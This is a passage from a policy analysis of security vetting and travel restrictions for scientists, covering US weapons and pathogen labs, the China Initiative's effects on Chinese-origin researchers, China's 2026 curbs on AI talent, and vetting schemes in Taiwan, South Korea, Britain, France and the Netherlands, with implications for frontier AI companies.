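In March 2000, Asian Pacific Americans in Higher Education asked Asian American scientists to boycott the federal laboratories, and a second scholarly organisation, the Association for Asian American Studies, did the same in May (Democracy Now!, *Downloading While Asian*). By July, Salon's *Secret costs* (2000) was citing a New York Times article on the decline in Asian and Asian American scientists applying for jobs at Los Alamos or accepting them. The laboratories offered to change their hiring and promotion practices if the boycott ended.

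Other things were driving scientists away at the same time. HPCwire (2000) reported that a senior scientist earning $90,000 at a government laboratory could earn 50% more at a private company, plus stock options. Laboratory officials blamed a decline in basic research and competition from industry as well as the spying allegations, according to an account on the website of the Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns against nuclear weapons. Budget problems had also cut hiring at the Sandia laboratories from more than 400 people in one year to fewer than 100 the next. These pressures would have reduced recruitment of every group, so they can't fully explain a fall among Asian applicants. Still, a fair estimate of the Lee effect would need application numbers for other groups over the same years.

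Officials also disagreed about whether the laboratories had treated Asian staff unfairly. The Department of Energy set up a task force of 19 federal and contractor employees, and a separate three-member delegation visited the three weapons laboratories in June 1999 to gather facts for it, according to the department's *Final Report* (2000). The task force collected many reports of bias. The department's inspector general then found no racial profiling of Asian scientists seeking clearances, according to *Investigation Finds No Bias Against Asians in U.S. Labs* (Glanz, 2001). These findings could both be right, since an office can decide clearances fairly while managers and colleagues treat people badly.

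The argument continued over pay. Congressional auditors compared salaries at the laboratories, and the activist who had launched the boycott told the Berkeley Daily Planet (2002) that their report confirmed everything he had said. A Los Alamos spokesman replied that the auditors had failed to account for education and years of service. Who was right may not have mattered much for recruitment, because a candidate with several offers could avoid the risk by taking another job.

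### Travel and visitors at the laboratories today

The Energy Department, which took over the weapons laboratories in 1977, has its own clearances, called Q and L. Staff who hold them report private trips abroad under SEAD 3, as other clearance holders do. The department must approve official trips in advance, and it briefs people going to countries it considers sensitive. Travel restrictions predate Lee's dismissal. In February 1998 the Clinton administration ordered limits on overseas trips by weapons laboratory staff and on access for foreign visitors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UC Scientist Connected to China Leaks Is Fired*.

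Congress went further with visitors in the defence act for fiscal 2025, which barred citizens and agents of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public areas of Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia from April 15, 2025 (Ambrose, 2024, *Congress Poised to Restrict NNSA Labs from Admitting Citizens of Four Countries*). *Restrictions on access to national security laboratories by foreign visitors*, the current text in the U.S. Code, also covers weapons factories and naval nuclear propulsion sites. It applies only to facilities that directly support the nuclear security mission, so a laboratory can treat a building used for basic science differently from one used for weapons.

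The ban does not apply to US permanent residents, international nuclear inspectors or people exchanging information on nonproliferation under a treaty. The Secretary of Energy can also waive it for an individual by certifying to Congress, at least 30 days before the visit, that the visit serves national security and will reveal nothing classified. Visitors from a longer list of sensitive countries can enter after a check of FBI and intelligence records, which Congress wants done within 15 days.

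Some legislators want to extend the ban to all 17 of the department's laboratories, most of which do mainly unclassified science. The Senate Intelligence Committee proposed this in 2024, with Cuba as a fifth country, but the final defence act left the proposal out. Senators Mike Lee and Tom Cotton tried again in March 2025 with the Guarding American Technology from Exploitation (GATE) Act. Democrats on the Senate energy committee were blocking it, according to the Office of Senator Mike Lee's *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs* (2026). A House version followed on August 13, 2026, according to AIP's *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2026* (2026). The Washington Free Beacon's *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (2026) reports that the House bill would apply even to people who already have permission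 to enter. The bill looks unlikely to pass because Democrats are about to control both chambers.

*US Lawmakers Aim to Limit Citizens of China and Russia* (Ambrose, 2024) reports that the laboratories gave about 40,000 foreign citizens access in fiscal 2023, including more than 8,000 from China and Russia. These figures include people who had access to information or technology but may not have visited. For fiscal 2025, a letter from the Office of Senator Mike Lee (2026) cites department data on Chinese nationals alone: about 1,900 short visits, 1,300 long research assignments and 2,100 people formally employed. Chinese nationals also used the laboratories' research facilities more than 5,000 times, in person or remotely, but one scientist could account for many of those uses. Because the 2023 and 2025 figures count different things, they don't show whether access rose or fell.

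Supporters of a wider ban argue that Chinese law obliges every Chinese citizen to help the country's intelligence services on demand. Paul Dabbar, a former under secretary for science at the department, made this argument to Congress and complained that existing rules leave too much to the judgement of laboratory employees, according to MeriTalk. The weapons laboratory ban exempts Chinese citizens who hold US green cards, even though that duty would apply to them too. Congress seems to have accepted that the legal duty alone isn't a good enough reason to exclude someone who has settled in the United States.

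The department objected in 2024, warning of a significant effect on its research, and the Biden White House said that even the narrower ban would limit work with Chinese and Russian experts on preventing the spread of weapons. That ban has been in force for less than two years, too short a time to judge its effect on recruitment. The department currently requires citizenship and a clearance for nearly all its classified work, and about 2,100 Chinese nationals hold jobs elsewhere in the laboratory system.

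### The FBI check for dangerous pathogens

Anthrax researchers worked with much less supervision than nuclear scientists until 2001, when someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and politicians, killing five people. Congress responded with two laws. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 listed categories of people who may not possess "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that the government considers most dangerous. The Bioterrorism Preparedness Act of 2002 required laboratories to register and to submit the names and fingerprints of everyone who needed access for an FBI security risk assessment.

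The assessment is an electronic records check, with no interviews of neighbours and no judgement of the whole person. *Pathogen Security* (Morse 2015) lists the disqualified groups, which include people with serious criminal convictions, fugitives, users of illegal drugs, people in the country unlawfully and people whom a court has committed to a mental institution. Citizens of countries that the State Department lists as sponsors of terrorism are also barred unless they are permanent residents. Officials can refuse others whom an agency reasonably suspects of terrorism or of working for a foreign power. China is not on the terrorism list, so a Chinese citizen on a work visa can be approved to handle anthrax, though she could not get a security clearance.

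The check is also quick. The FBI had 3,855 applications waiting in November 2003, but a year later it was routinely finishing them within 45 days. The Federal Select Agent Program, which administers the rules, had 8,902 approved people at the end of 2024. That year it granted 4,210 approvals and denied 18 people, about one in 235. Seven of the 18 were in the country unlawfully. Denials this rare can't by themselves shrink a field's workforce much, although some scientists may not apply because they expect to fail.

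It is harder to establish whether the check has prevented an attack. Morse, who worked for the agency that enforces the rules, notes that laboratories reported no thefts of select agents between 2004 and 2010, but thefts may have been just as rare before, when nobody collected reports. The FBI concluded that the 2001 attacker was Bruce Ivins, an American anthrax specialist at an army laboratory, who died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. If the FBI was right, the attacker passed the new check and kept his access for years after it began. In 2012 the government added continuing assessments of suitability for people who work with the most dangerous agents.

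### What Dias and colleagues measured

Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, used published papers to look for damage to the science. They compared research on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002, counting papers, authors, new authors and collaborations between institutions. They used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that causes hospital infections but is not a select agent, as a comparison. They also measured the number of papers relative to federal research funding.

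By most of these measures the field grew. More people published more papers from more institutions. New authors kept entering the field, although more of them left than in *Klebsiella* research. Collaboration with foreign scientists increased in Ebola research. In anthrax research it decreased, but only in work that did not use live, virulent bacteria. Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* reported that international work had declined for both pathogens, but the paper found a decline only for anthrax.

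However, the cost of each paper rose sharply. The table uses the figures Morse took from the study, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Subject | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not regulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Research on *Klebsiella*, the unregulated bacterium, also became more expensive, so the security rules can't explain the whole increase in anthrax and Ebola costs. If those costs would otherwise have risen by the same proportion, the remaining increase is about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola.

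Even these lower figures probably overstate the effect of the rules. The anthrax letters led to a rush of government money as well as new regulations, and a field that suddenly receives much more money often produces fewer papers per dollar. Morse points out that the study did not account for the kind of research or for the high cost of animal experiments in the most secure laboratories. *Klebsiella* research needs few such laboratories, so the comparison doesn't control for those costs.

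Vetting is probably only a small part of the burden the rules impose. Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, told Grant that researchers complained mainly of paperwork, and that money was going to cameras, guards and walls. Researchers had to record exact volumes when they moved samples between containers in the same laboratory. But thorough vetting can be slow. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at an army laboratory with its own, stricter rules, said newcomers waited about a month for access in 1998 and six to nine months by 2010, because of background checks and psychological and medical tests.

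Some well-known scientists announced that they would give up select agents rather than comply with the law. Most of those who stayed seem to have accepted the vetting. In one survey that Morse cites, 93.4% of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents, and they rated the FBI check the most effective part of the system. People who had already left the field would presumably have been less positive. *Opportunity cost case studies BSAT regulations and DURC policies* (2018), a study of the burden the pathogen rules placed on research institutions, found little or no quantitative data on lost staff or lost knowledge.

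### Differences from frontier AI

The government was the only customer for nuclear weapons research, and it also paid the salaries and owned the results. Anyone who wanted to design American warheads had to accept a clearance, because no company could legally offer the same job without one. An AI researcher who dislikes one company's rules can do similar work at another, at home or abroad. By 2000 the weapons laboratories were already losing computer scientists to start-ups that paid better and required no clearance. AI companies that required clearances would at least pay more than the laboratories did.

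Slow vetting takes up a larger share of employees' time when turnover is high. A physicist who waits eight months for a clearance and stays at Los Alamos for twenty years loases about 3% of that time. An engineer who stays at an AI company for two years would lose a third of that time to the same wait. Companies could give new employees less sensitive work while they wait, as the weapons laboratories do, if they had enough of it.

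The laboratories could keep foreign scientists partly because they could separate open research from weapons design. AI companies would find this harder. Many of their researchers work on the training methods the companies most want to protect, and the results go into products sold around the world within months. A company could still restrict access to its model weights and a few of its most important methods. If it restricted access to its whole research division, it would have no equivalent of the open laboratory where those 459 foreign nationals worked.

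In some ways, pathogen research is more like frontier AI than nuclear research is. Its scientists work for many employers, publish their results and train foreign students, and most of them accepted a quick check with clear criteria. But public money for the field grew quickly just as the rules came in, which helped laboratories absorb the cost. An AI company would have to pay for its own compliance.

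A laboratory can lock a pathogen in a freezer and limit who has the key. An AI company can restrict access to model weights in a similar way, but not to training methods. Guarding laboratory stocks gives less protection than it seems to, because a determined microbiologist can isolate many select agents from soil or sick animals. Guarding AI methods would also give less protection than it seems to when a rival can discover them for itself or find them in published research.

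## Studies of how suspicion and restriction affect foreign-born scientists

Weapons scientists and anthrax researchers know that the government will vet them, but in 2018 federal investigators began investigating university scientists, most of whom had no clearance and did no classified work. Researchers have since used surveys and millions of publication and grant records to measure how these scientists reacted. These studies are the best evidence on whether suspicion drives foreign-born scientists away, but none tests a travel rule, and few cover AI.

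### The China Initiative and the NIH letters

In November 2018 Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign against Chinese economic espionage. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that investigators openly pursued about 150 academic scientists and prosecutors charged two dozen. Most of the academic cases were about undisclosed ties to Chinese institutions rather than spying. The best-known defendant was Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, whom agents arrested in January 2021. Prosecutors dropped all the charges a year later, but by then his research group had dispersed.

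The department retired the programme's name in February 2022. Thorp (2022) argued in *The China Initiative must end* that the programme had turned up too little illegal activity to justify the expense and heartache.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most federal medical research, ran a separate inquiry. In August 2018 its director wrote to universities about foreign funding that scientists had not disclosed. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) reports that by July 2021 the known cases involved 214 scientists at at least 93 institutions, and that nine in ten concerned China. Some of these scientists lost grants or jobs, but few faced criminal investigation.

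### What scientists said they might do

Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at US universities between December 2021 and March 2022. They found that 61% had thought about leaving the country, and 45% of those who had ever held a federal grant wanted to avoid applying for another. They also reported that 72% did not feel safe as researchers in the United States, but that figure combines 51% who felt unsafe with 21% who were unsure.

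The survey went out through professional associations and a campaign group that formed after Chen's arrest, so nobody knows what share of recipients replied. Xie and colleagues warn that people hurt by the Initiative were more likely to answer, and that some may have given the answers they thought the organisers wanted. Both problems would exaggerate the harm. But the sample was older than the Chinese-origin faculty in census data, and junior faculty were more likely to consider leaving, so the age difference would understate it.

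A University of Michigan survey that Xie and colleagues use for comparison had a known response rate of 32% and found less interest in leaving. About 32% of its 295 respondents had thought about moving to Asia and 26% about moving to another Western country, compared with 46% or 47% for each in the larger survey. Neither survey has a baseline from before 2018. Having thought about leaving also falls well short of planning to leave, and 89% of Xie's respondents wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

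Among respondents who wanted to avoid federal grants, 84% feared legal liability for mistakes in forms and disclosures, and 66% feared that their Chinese collaborations would put them under suspicion. Any reporting rule for AI researchers would also involve forms and disclosures.

In the previous two years, 42% of respondents had received a disclosure inquiry from their own university. Once the analysis controlled for fear, these respondents were no more likely than others to want to leave or avoid grants. This less noticed result may mean that routine questions from an employer do little harm by themselves. But the inquiries may have caused some of the fear, in which case controlling for it would hide part of their effect.

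### How many left

The published version of the study counted 19,955 scientists of Chinese descent who started their careers in the United States and moved abroad between 2010 and 2021. *Reverse Brain Drain?*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, reports that the yearly number rose from 900 to 2,621 and that departures increased by 75% after the China Initiative began. The share going to mainland China or Hong Kong rose from 48% to 67%. The method relies on Chinese surnames and the addresses listed in scientists' papers, so it misses anyone who works at a company and doesn't publish.

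Chemistry World notes that scientists were already leaving before 2018, so the 75% increase does not isolate the Initiative's effect. It quotes the study as describing a higher departure rate in the last three years. If the comparison is between 2019–2021 and the nine years before, an even rise from 900 to 2,621 would by itself have produced an increase of about 60%.

The 2022 preprint lists yearly moves to China by discipline, which allows a closer check of the field nearest to AI. In engineering and computer science, these moves rose from 77 in 2010 to 196 in 2018, growing by about 12.4% a year, or about 15 more people each year. The table compares the later numbers with what each trend would have produced if it had continued.

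| Year | Actual moves to China | If growth had stayed at 12.4% a year | If each year had added 15 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 202 | 220 | 211 |
| 2020 | 244 | 248 | 226 |
| 2021 | 298 | 278 | 241 |
| Total | 744 | 746 | 678 |

The first assumption implies no extra departures, and the second implies 66 over three years. Departures exceeded both projections only in 2021, which fits a delayed reaction, since a scientist who moved in 2019 may not have published from a Chinese address until later. Pandemic travel restrictions probably held some people back, so the Initiative may have made more people want to leave than these numbers show. Even so, the numbers are far below 61% of the workforce.

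The number of people who could leave was also growing. *Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024) covers 1,078 computer science professors of Chinese descent in the United States. Their number grew by about 10% a year from 2000, and about half started after 2018. These figures probably overstate the growth, because professors who had already left don't appear in the earlier years. But they suggest that departures can rise for a decade without much change in any one person's chance of leaving.

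### What happened to those who stayed

Most scientists stayed, and some of them became less productive. Jia and colleagues studied life scientists who ran research groups at US institutions. They compared 35,140 who had published with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 who had published only with colleagues in other foreign countries, and looked at how the gap between the groups changed after the NIH letters. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general slowdown in publishing.

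After 2018 the group with China ties published about 2% fewer papers in PubMed, the main index of medical research, and citations to its papers fell by about 10% relative to the other group. Jia and colleagues can't tell whether the work got worse or other scientists became less willing to cite it. People of Asian descent made up only 28.5% of the group with China ties. On average, the declines were about the same for Asian and non-Asian scientists, although they were larger for Asian scientists on NIH-funded work.

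Interviews with 12 scientists suggested why. Two had lost NIH funding for several years. Others had lost access to Chinese laboratories, equipment or graduate students, or had changed topics to avoid working with China.

*Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, a preprint by Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), covers fields beyond medicine. It matched 6,926 US scientists who had at least three papers with Chinese co-authors to 13,685 similar scientists whose foreign collaborations were all with other countries. After 2018, the scientists with Chinese co-authors received 17.5% less federal funding a year than the comparison group and were more likely to change topics. Changing topics protected many scientists from losing funding, but not those who were junior, of Asian descent or in the most sensitive fields.

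By the end of 2021, 92% of the group with China ties were still publishing, compared with 95% of the others. The gap was widest in fields that included engineering and computing. These figures don't measure emigration. Li and colleagues counted people as having stopped only if they published nothing for three years, so a professor who moved to Beijing and kept publishing would still count as active. A computer scientist who left a university for an AI company that keeps its research secret might count as having stopped, even though the company would have gained a researcher.

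### Prosecutions, the pandemic and visas

Chinese scientists in the United States faced three changes within about two years: the Justice Department began its prosecutions, the US government tightened student visa rules, and the pandemic closed borders. The studies only partly separate the effects of these changes.

Jia and colleagues best address the pandemic as an alternative explanation. The decline they measured began in 2019 and was larger in fields that depended more on NIH money or on collaboration with China. But China kept its borders closed until 2023, longer than most countries, so the pandemic probably affected scientists with Chinese partners more than those with German ones, and comparing the two groups can't remove that difference.

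The same study provides a rough test of whether investigations caused the decline. The decline was no larger among scientists at universities with a publicly known investigation than among the rest, although it should have been if scientists mainly reacted to cases around them. Fear may have spread through the whole country, as one would expect after the arrest of a prominent MIT professor. Something other than the investigations may also have caused part of the decline. No study estimates the effect of the prosecutions alone.

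The best evidence on the effects of visas and the general political mood concerns students. *Building a Wall Around Science*, a 2024 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, estimates that between 2016 and 2019 ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to attend a US doctoral programme, and that those who did attend became 4% less likely to stay in the US after graduating. Both declines came before the pandemic and mostly before the China Initiative. Many of these students chose other English-speaking countries, so American labs lost recruits to places like Britain and Canada as well as to China.

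Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) cites newer causes of departure: uncertain research funding under the second Trump administration, China's larger research budgets and the poor promotion prospects of Asian staff at American employers. It also cites a Stanford study which found that the number of scientists returning to China each year rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022. The study used journals in chemistry, physics and the life sciences, plus a few general titles, so it provides little evidence about AI.

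### AI researchers in particular

The most direct evidence on AI is *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang 2025), a Carnegie Endowment follow-up of 100 leading Chinese researchers. Most had stayed at US institutions. Of the 13 who left, ten went to China and three went elsewhere. With a sample of 100, the true share returning to China could plausibly be from 5% to 17%. The study also has no comparison group, such as researchers from India or Germany, to show how many would have left anyway.

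Counting the people who left also understates their importance. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and founded Moonshot AI, now one of China's leading developers. Two others took senior jobs at large Chinese technology companies.

Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave*, traced people who earned American science and engineering doctorates between 1980 and 2019. Between 20% and 30% of those in AI left within 15 years, and the rate across all fields had been stable for decades. Their data on moves within five years of graduation run to 2024, so they include the years of the China Initiative. But they cover only graduates with at least five publications, and many employees of frontier AI companies have fewer.

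Shvadron and colleagues used patents to estimate how much the United States loses when a scientist leaves. American patent holders account for about 70% of the patent citations to work that scientists did before leaving, and about 50% of those to work they did afterwards. The new country's share rises from about 2% to 10%. The United States therefore keeps much of the benefit, which supports the argument of Hannas, Chang and Chou in *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question* (2024) that the return of famous scientists may hurt the United States less than people assume.

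AI companies keep many of their training methods secret, but anyone who knows them takes them along to the next job. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, quoted in Times Higher Education, worries most about this kind of unwritten knowledge. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting America’s S&T Ecosystem* argues that when the government denies a researcher a grant on security grounds, she still has the idea and now has a reason to take it elsewhere. A badly designed vetting rule could thus lead people to take abroad some of the knowledge it was meant to protect.

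### From universities to AI companies

The 17.5% and 10% figures don't apply to an AI company, because its researchers don't depend on federal grants and few need a Chinese laboratory to do their work. But they could still fear making a mistake on a form. Michael Shannon, whose firm assesses research security, said in *US research enterprise seeks to retain leadership while upping security* (Physics Today, 2025) that 75–80% of US-funded researchers with international connections had failed to report something. He considered only 3–5% of omissions deliberate. His firm sells help with this problem, so he may be overestimating it, but a rule that punished every omission would mostly punish careless people.

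Clear rules might frighten people less than the Initiative did. Many of its academic defendants were prosecuted over disclosure rules that their universities had barely checked before. In the Federation of American Scientists' article, a former White House research-security official argues that vague rules push university administrators to forbid more than the government asks. Caroline Wagner, who studies international collaboration, told Physics Today that telling scientists what is and isn't allowed could make them less fearful. According to *Pandora's Box*, a leading Asian American scholars' group also called for written, specific policies when the NIH director acknowledged in 2024 that the agency's inquiries had created a difficult climate for Asian scientists.

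This is plausible, and the fact that the pathogen researchers accepted a quick FBI check with published criteria supports it. But no study has compared scientists under clear rules with scientists under vague ones, and a clear rule can still be harsh. In February 2025 about 60 non-citizens, mostly from China, lost access to the main Livermore campus because of the ban on visitors from four countries. The ban was clear, but it left some of them without the equipment they needed for their experiments.

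Questions alone can also discourage travel, much as a ban would. Peter Littlewood, a former director of Argonne National Laboratory, told Physics Today that energy officials never told him not to go to China. Instead, they asked more and more questions about each trip and let him know that the legal department would be grateful if he stayed at home, and he understood that they didn't want him to go. A company that requires only a report before each trip could have the same effect if its security team treats every report as a problem.

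The most obvious difference is that AI companies can pay far more than universities, but high pay offsets a travel rule only if other employers don't pay just as well. Suppose one lab offers an engineer $600,000 and requires permission for trips to China, while another offers $580,000 and has no such rule. If she would give up $50,000 a year to visit her parents freely, she takes the second job, because it pays only $20,000 less. If every American lab had the rule, her alternatives would be Chinese companies, which often pay a half or a third as much, or employers in London, Paris and Toronto. Many established staff would then stay, although the rule would put off some candidates who would have accepted the same offer without it.

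The studies are least useful for predicting the effects of restricting family visits. The Initiative made scientists afraid to collaborate with colleagues in China, but they could choose other colleagues or another topic. An engineer whose parents live in China has no similar substitute for visiting them. A rule requiring permission for these visits could therefore drive away more people with close family in China than the studies suggest, even if it had no effect on everyone else.

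### The freedom to leave

Some people argue that open societies recruit better because people can come and go. A 27-year-old from Shanghai considering a job in San Francisco doesn't know whether her father will need care in five years, or whether she will want to start a company at home. Taking the job commits her to little if she can leave whenever she likes, but if the job limits her travel, she has to consider how strict those limits might be by then, and she may want more money or go elsewhere.

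The Carnegie results fit this argument, since most of the researchers stayed though they were free to leave. But they also had good salaries, access to scarce computing power and excellent colleagues, which may have mattered more. Simon (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, a foreign-policy think tank, argues that talent becomes an advantage only when institutions can turn it into knowledge and products. On that view, researchers might accept much inconvenience to work where institutions are best.

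Many foreign staff already travel less freely than their passports allow. *Student hostages in culture war*, a 2025 journal editorial, argued that after officials detained several travelling academics, scientists based in the United States would weigh the risks before going to conferences abroad. A researcher on a visa who worries about getting back in may skip a trip to Shanghai even if her employer has no rule about it. A rule requiring permission to travel might change little for her that year, but a good deal once she has a green card and worries less about travelling.

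### China's travel curbs of 2026

China has begun to restrict foreign travel by AI researchers, which offers a possible test of the argument. Until this year some engineers at private companies had to report foreign trips but did not necessarily need approval. In May 2026 anonymous sources told Bloomberg that government agencies had begun to require approval for selected people at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Officials choose people for their importance to the country, not just for their rank or employer, and nobody outside the government knows how many they have chosen.

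In September the Chinese government extended the requirement to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Separate rules on enforcing exit bans took effect on September 15 and cover possible breaches of industrial and technological security. These measures do not ban travel completely, but the reports mention no way for a Chinese researcher to get off the list, whereas an American contractor can escape the clearance rules by resigning.

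The curbs could affect recruitment by making Chinese researchers abroad hesitant to go home and by prompting young engineers in China to leave before they become important enough to restrict. In its reports, Bloomberg expects both problems. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, joked to Information Age that the journeys home that China has encouraged "might be one way journeys".

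No one has yet published counts of refused trips, declined offers or early departures that would show whether either has happened. In September, Times Higher Education was still reporting that Chinese scientists were returning in growing numbers, including more than a dozen prominent ones this year. But its examples are mostly academics, many of whom would have negotiated their moves before May, and those curbs were aimed at private companies. A drop in recruitment would probably take a year or more to appear in publication records, and might never appear there for companies that publish little.

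Supporters of vetting can argue from the same events that if China requires approval for whole families, an American lab could ask its staff to report trips, or even refuse a few, and still be the freer place to work. The argument is fair for a researcher choosing only between San Francisco and Hangzhou. It is weaker for anyone who could also work in London or Toronto, and the students who turned away from American doctoral programmes after 2016 often made that kind of choice.

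China's curbs would also make an American rule harder on some families. Suppose a researcher in San Francisco has a brother who runs an AI company in Hangzhou. He now needs Beijing's approval to visit her, and his wife and children may need it too. If they can't come to California, the family can meet only when she goes to China. An American official would have good reason to worry about that trip, since she knows valuable secrets and the Chinese government watches her brother closely. If the official also refused to let her go, she might not see him for years.

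## Travel and access controls on civilian scientists in other democracies

Taiwan requires some civilian scientists to get government permission before they visit China, which no American official text of 2026 proposes. South Korea, Britain and France control technical staff in milder ways, and the Dutch government spent four years on a screening law before deciding that its plan was unworkable. These rules provide working examples of most of the duties that are vague in American proposals, though no government designed them for frontier AI companies.

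### Taiwan's permits for trips to China

Article 9 of Taiwan's law on relations with mainland China restricts travel there. According to the law firm Lee and Li, it covers people who work on a "national core critical technology", or did so within the past three years, if a government agency commissioned the work or funded more than a set share of it. They must apply for permission to a committee of officials from the interior and justice ministries, the National Security Bureau and the Mainland Affairs Council, which handles relations with China. The committee can approve trips made on behalf of the applicant's organisation, according to the Taipei Times (2022).

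The rule took effect on April 28, 2023, and applies even to someone who only changes planes in China, the Taipei Times (2023) reported. The fine for going without permission is NT$2 million to NT$10 million (about $65,000 to $325,000), according to Taiwan News.

Officials have to consider the trip and approve it, and resigning doesn't end this requirement. An engineer who left a covered project in June 2026 will still need permission to attend a cousin's wedding in Xiamen in May 2029. Under SEAD 3, an American who gives up her access can make such a trip immediately.

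But the rule depends on public money, so it covers fewer people than its title suggests. An engineer who develops a new chip entirely at her employer's expense doesn't need this permission, even if China would value her knowledge more than that of a colleague on a subsidised project. The Economic Democracy Union, a Taiwanese campaign group, complained that the original proposal was too narrow and would not do enough to stop the theft of trade secrets (Taipei Times, 2021). An American copy of the rule would miss most staff at frontier AI companies, because these companies pay for most of their own research.

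The rule also applies only to technologies the government has listed. The first list, from December 2023, had 22 items in fields such as defence, space, agriculture, semiconductors and information security (Mao, Yu and Tien, *Investing In... 2026*, 2026). The cabinet approved a further draft in December 2025, but it would newly require legislators and lower-ranking civil servants to seek approval (Taipei Times, 2025), not engineers at private companies.

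The law's text can't show how many trips the committee refuses, how many people it fines, or whether engineers avoid subsidised projects to keep their freedom to travel. Such avoidance would be awkward for Taiwan, since a company could exempt its staff from the rule by turning down government money.

### South Korea's designated specialists

South Korea relies more on employers. Its *Act on Special Measures*, which promotes and protects strategic industries, has been in force since August 2022, according to Chambers' *Korea implements new act on special measures for strengthening and protecting competitiveness*. The industry minister designates "strategic technologies" on a list that the ministry updates every year, according to the law firm Shin & Kim. A company with one of these technologies must control access to its premises and sign confidentiality and turnover agreements with the staff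 who handle it. The company can then ask the minister to designate particular employees as specialists. A committee chaired by the prime minister discusses the request before the minister makes the designation.

The company may sign a contract with a designated specialist that can restrict her from joining a foreign company in the same business for a set period, and can also require her to report where she works after she leaves. The company can ask the minister for her immigration records if she consents, or if there is serious concern that the technology will leak abroad. The justice ministry must supply the records unless it has a compelling reason not to.

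Article 14 of the Act, which contains these powers, doesn't require the specialist to report a trip or ask permission for it. She could spend a weekend in Shenzhen without telling anyone, but her employer could find out later from border records. Google had no such power over Linwei Ding, and a colleague scanned Ding's badge in California while he was in China. Even with that power, Google would have needed Ding's consent or a serious reason to request his records, so they would have confirmed a suspicion rather than raised one. A Korean company could presumably get that consent when the specialist signs her contract and then check her travel routinely.

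The Act also directs the government to support specialists' careers and encourage them to stay in Korean industry, and allows it to pay part of the cost. This makes the arrangement more of an exchange than Taiwan's travel rule, at least for specialists who had no plans to leave.

South Korea's December 2024 plan for protecting industrial technology includes a study of whether to screen skilled migrants, according to *Ongewenste kennis- en technologieoverdracht via kenniswerkers bij bedrijven* (2026), a ten-country comparison by the Dutch economics ministry.

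### British vetting and French restricted zones

British national security vetting, like the American system, requires a sponsor, which must be a government department or a contractor with classified work. A company can't sponsor its staff merely because its technology is valuable. The main levels are Security Check, for regular access to secret material, and Developed Vetting, for top secret material. Developed Vetting includes a long interview about the applicant's private life. Clearance holders must report changes such as a marriage or a new partner, and a sponsoring department can add its own travel rules.

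British vetting is much more flexible about foreign citizens than American vetting. Some posts are open only to British citizens, but vetting itself has no general citizenship requirement. Officials want applicants to have lived in Britain long enough to have a record they can check, normally five years for Security Check and ten for Developed Vetting.

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. If the Ministry of Defence hired the company for classified work, it could sponsor the staff on that contract for security vetting, and an Indian engineer who had lived in London for six years could be among them. Her colleagues who train commercial models wouldn't need vetting. To cover them, the British government would have to classify their work or create a new scheme, much as the American government would.

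Britain also screens some foreign students and researchers before they can work in sensitive fields at universities and research institutes. A recent British review of this policy, which the Dutch economics ministry cites, found that threats evolved so fast that the measures sometimes lagged behind the technology. Britain and Canada have discussed whether to extend such policies to start-ups that grow out of university research. DeepMind is no longer a start-up and isn't part of a university, so such an extension might still not cover it.

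In France, an institution or private company can agree with the government to create restricted zones on its premises, known as *zones à régime restrictif*. Before admitting anyone to a zone, the head of the institution must ask the responsible ministry for an opinion, which can take up to two months, and may admit the person only if the opinion is favourable. Someone who enters without authorisation risks six months in prison and a fine of €7,500. The check controls only access to the zone, so a researcher who works there can still travel to China.

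A developer such as Mistral could put the machines that hold its model weights in a restricted zone and leave its other offices open. This would protect its training methods less than its weights.

Other countries in the Dutch comparison check different groups. Since 2024 Australia has been able to refuse or cancel a foreigner's visa if there is an unreasonable risk that they will pass on critical technology. Japan has a new system for vetting people who handle confidential economic information, including some at private companies. A German bill of October 2024 would tighten checks on staff at critical infrastructure companies such as railways.

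### Why the Dutch plan failed

The Dutch plan came closest to vetting civilian AI researchers as a group. Education minister Robbert Dijkgraaf announced it in 2022, and the government published a draft law in April 2025. Officials would have checked about 8,000 new researchers and master's students a year, whatever their nationality, in fields including AI, quantum technology and chips, according to Tweakers' *Nederlands kabinet wil vanaf medio 2027 technologiewetenschappers screenen*. The checks would have covered about 40% of newly hired researchers in science and technology, according to *Opnieuw uitstel screening van wetenschappers in gevoelige vakgebieden* (2026) in the Dutch university magazine Punt.

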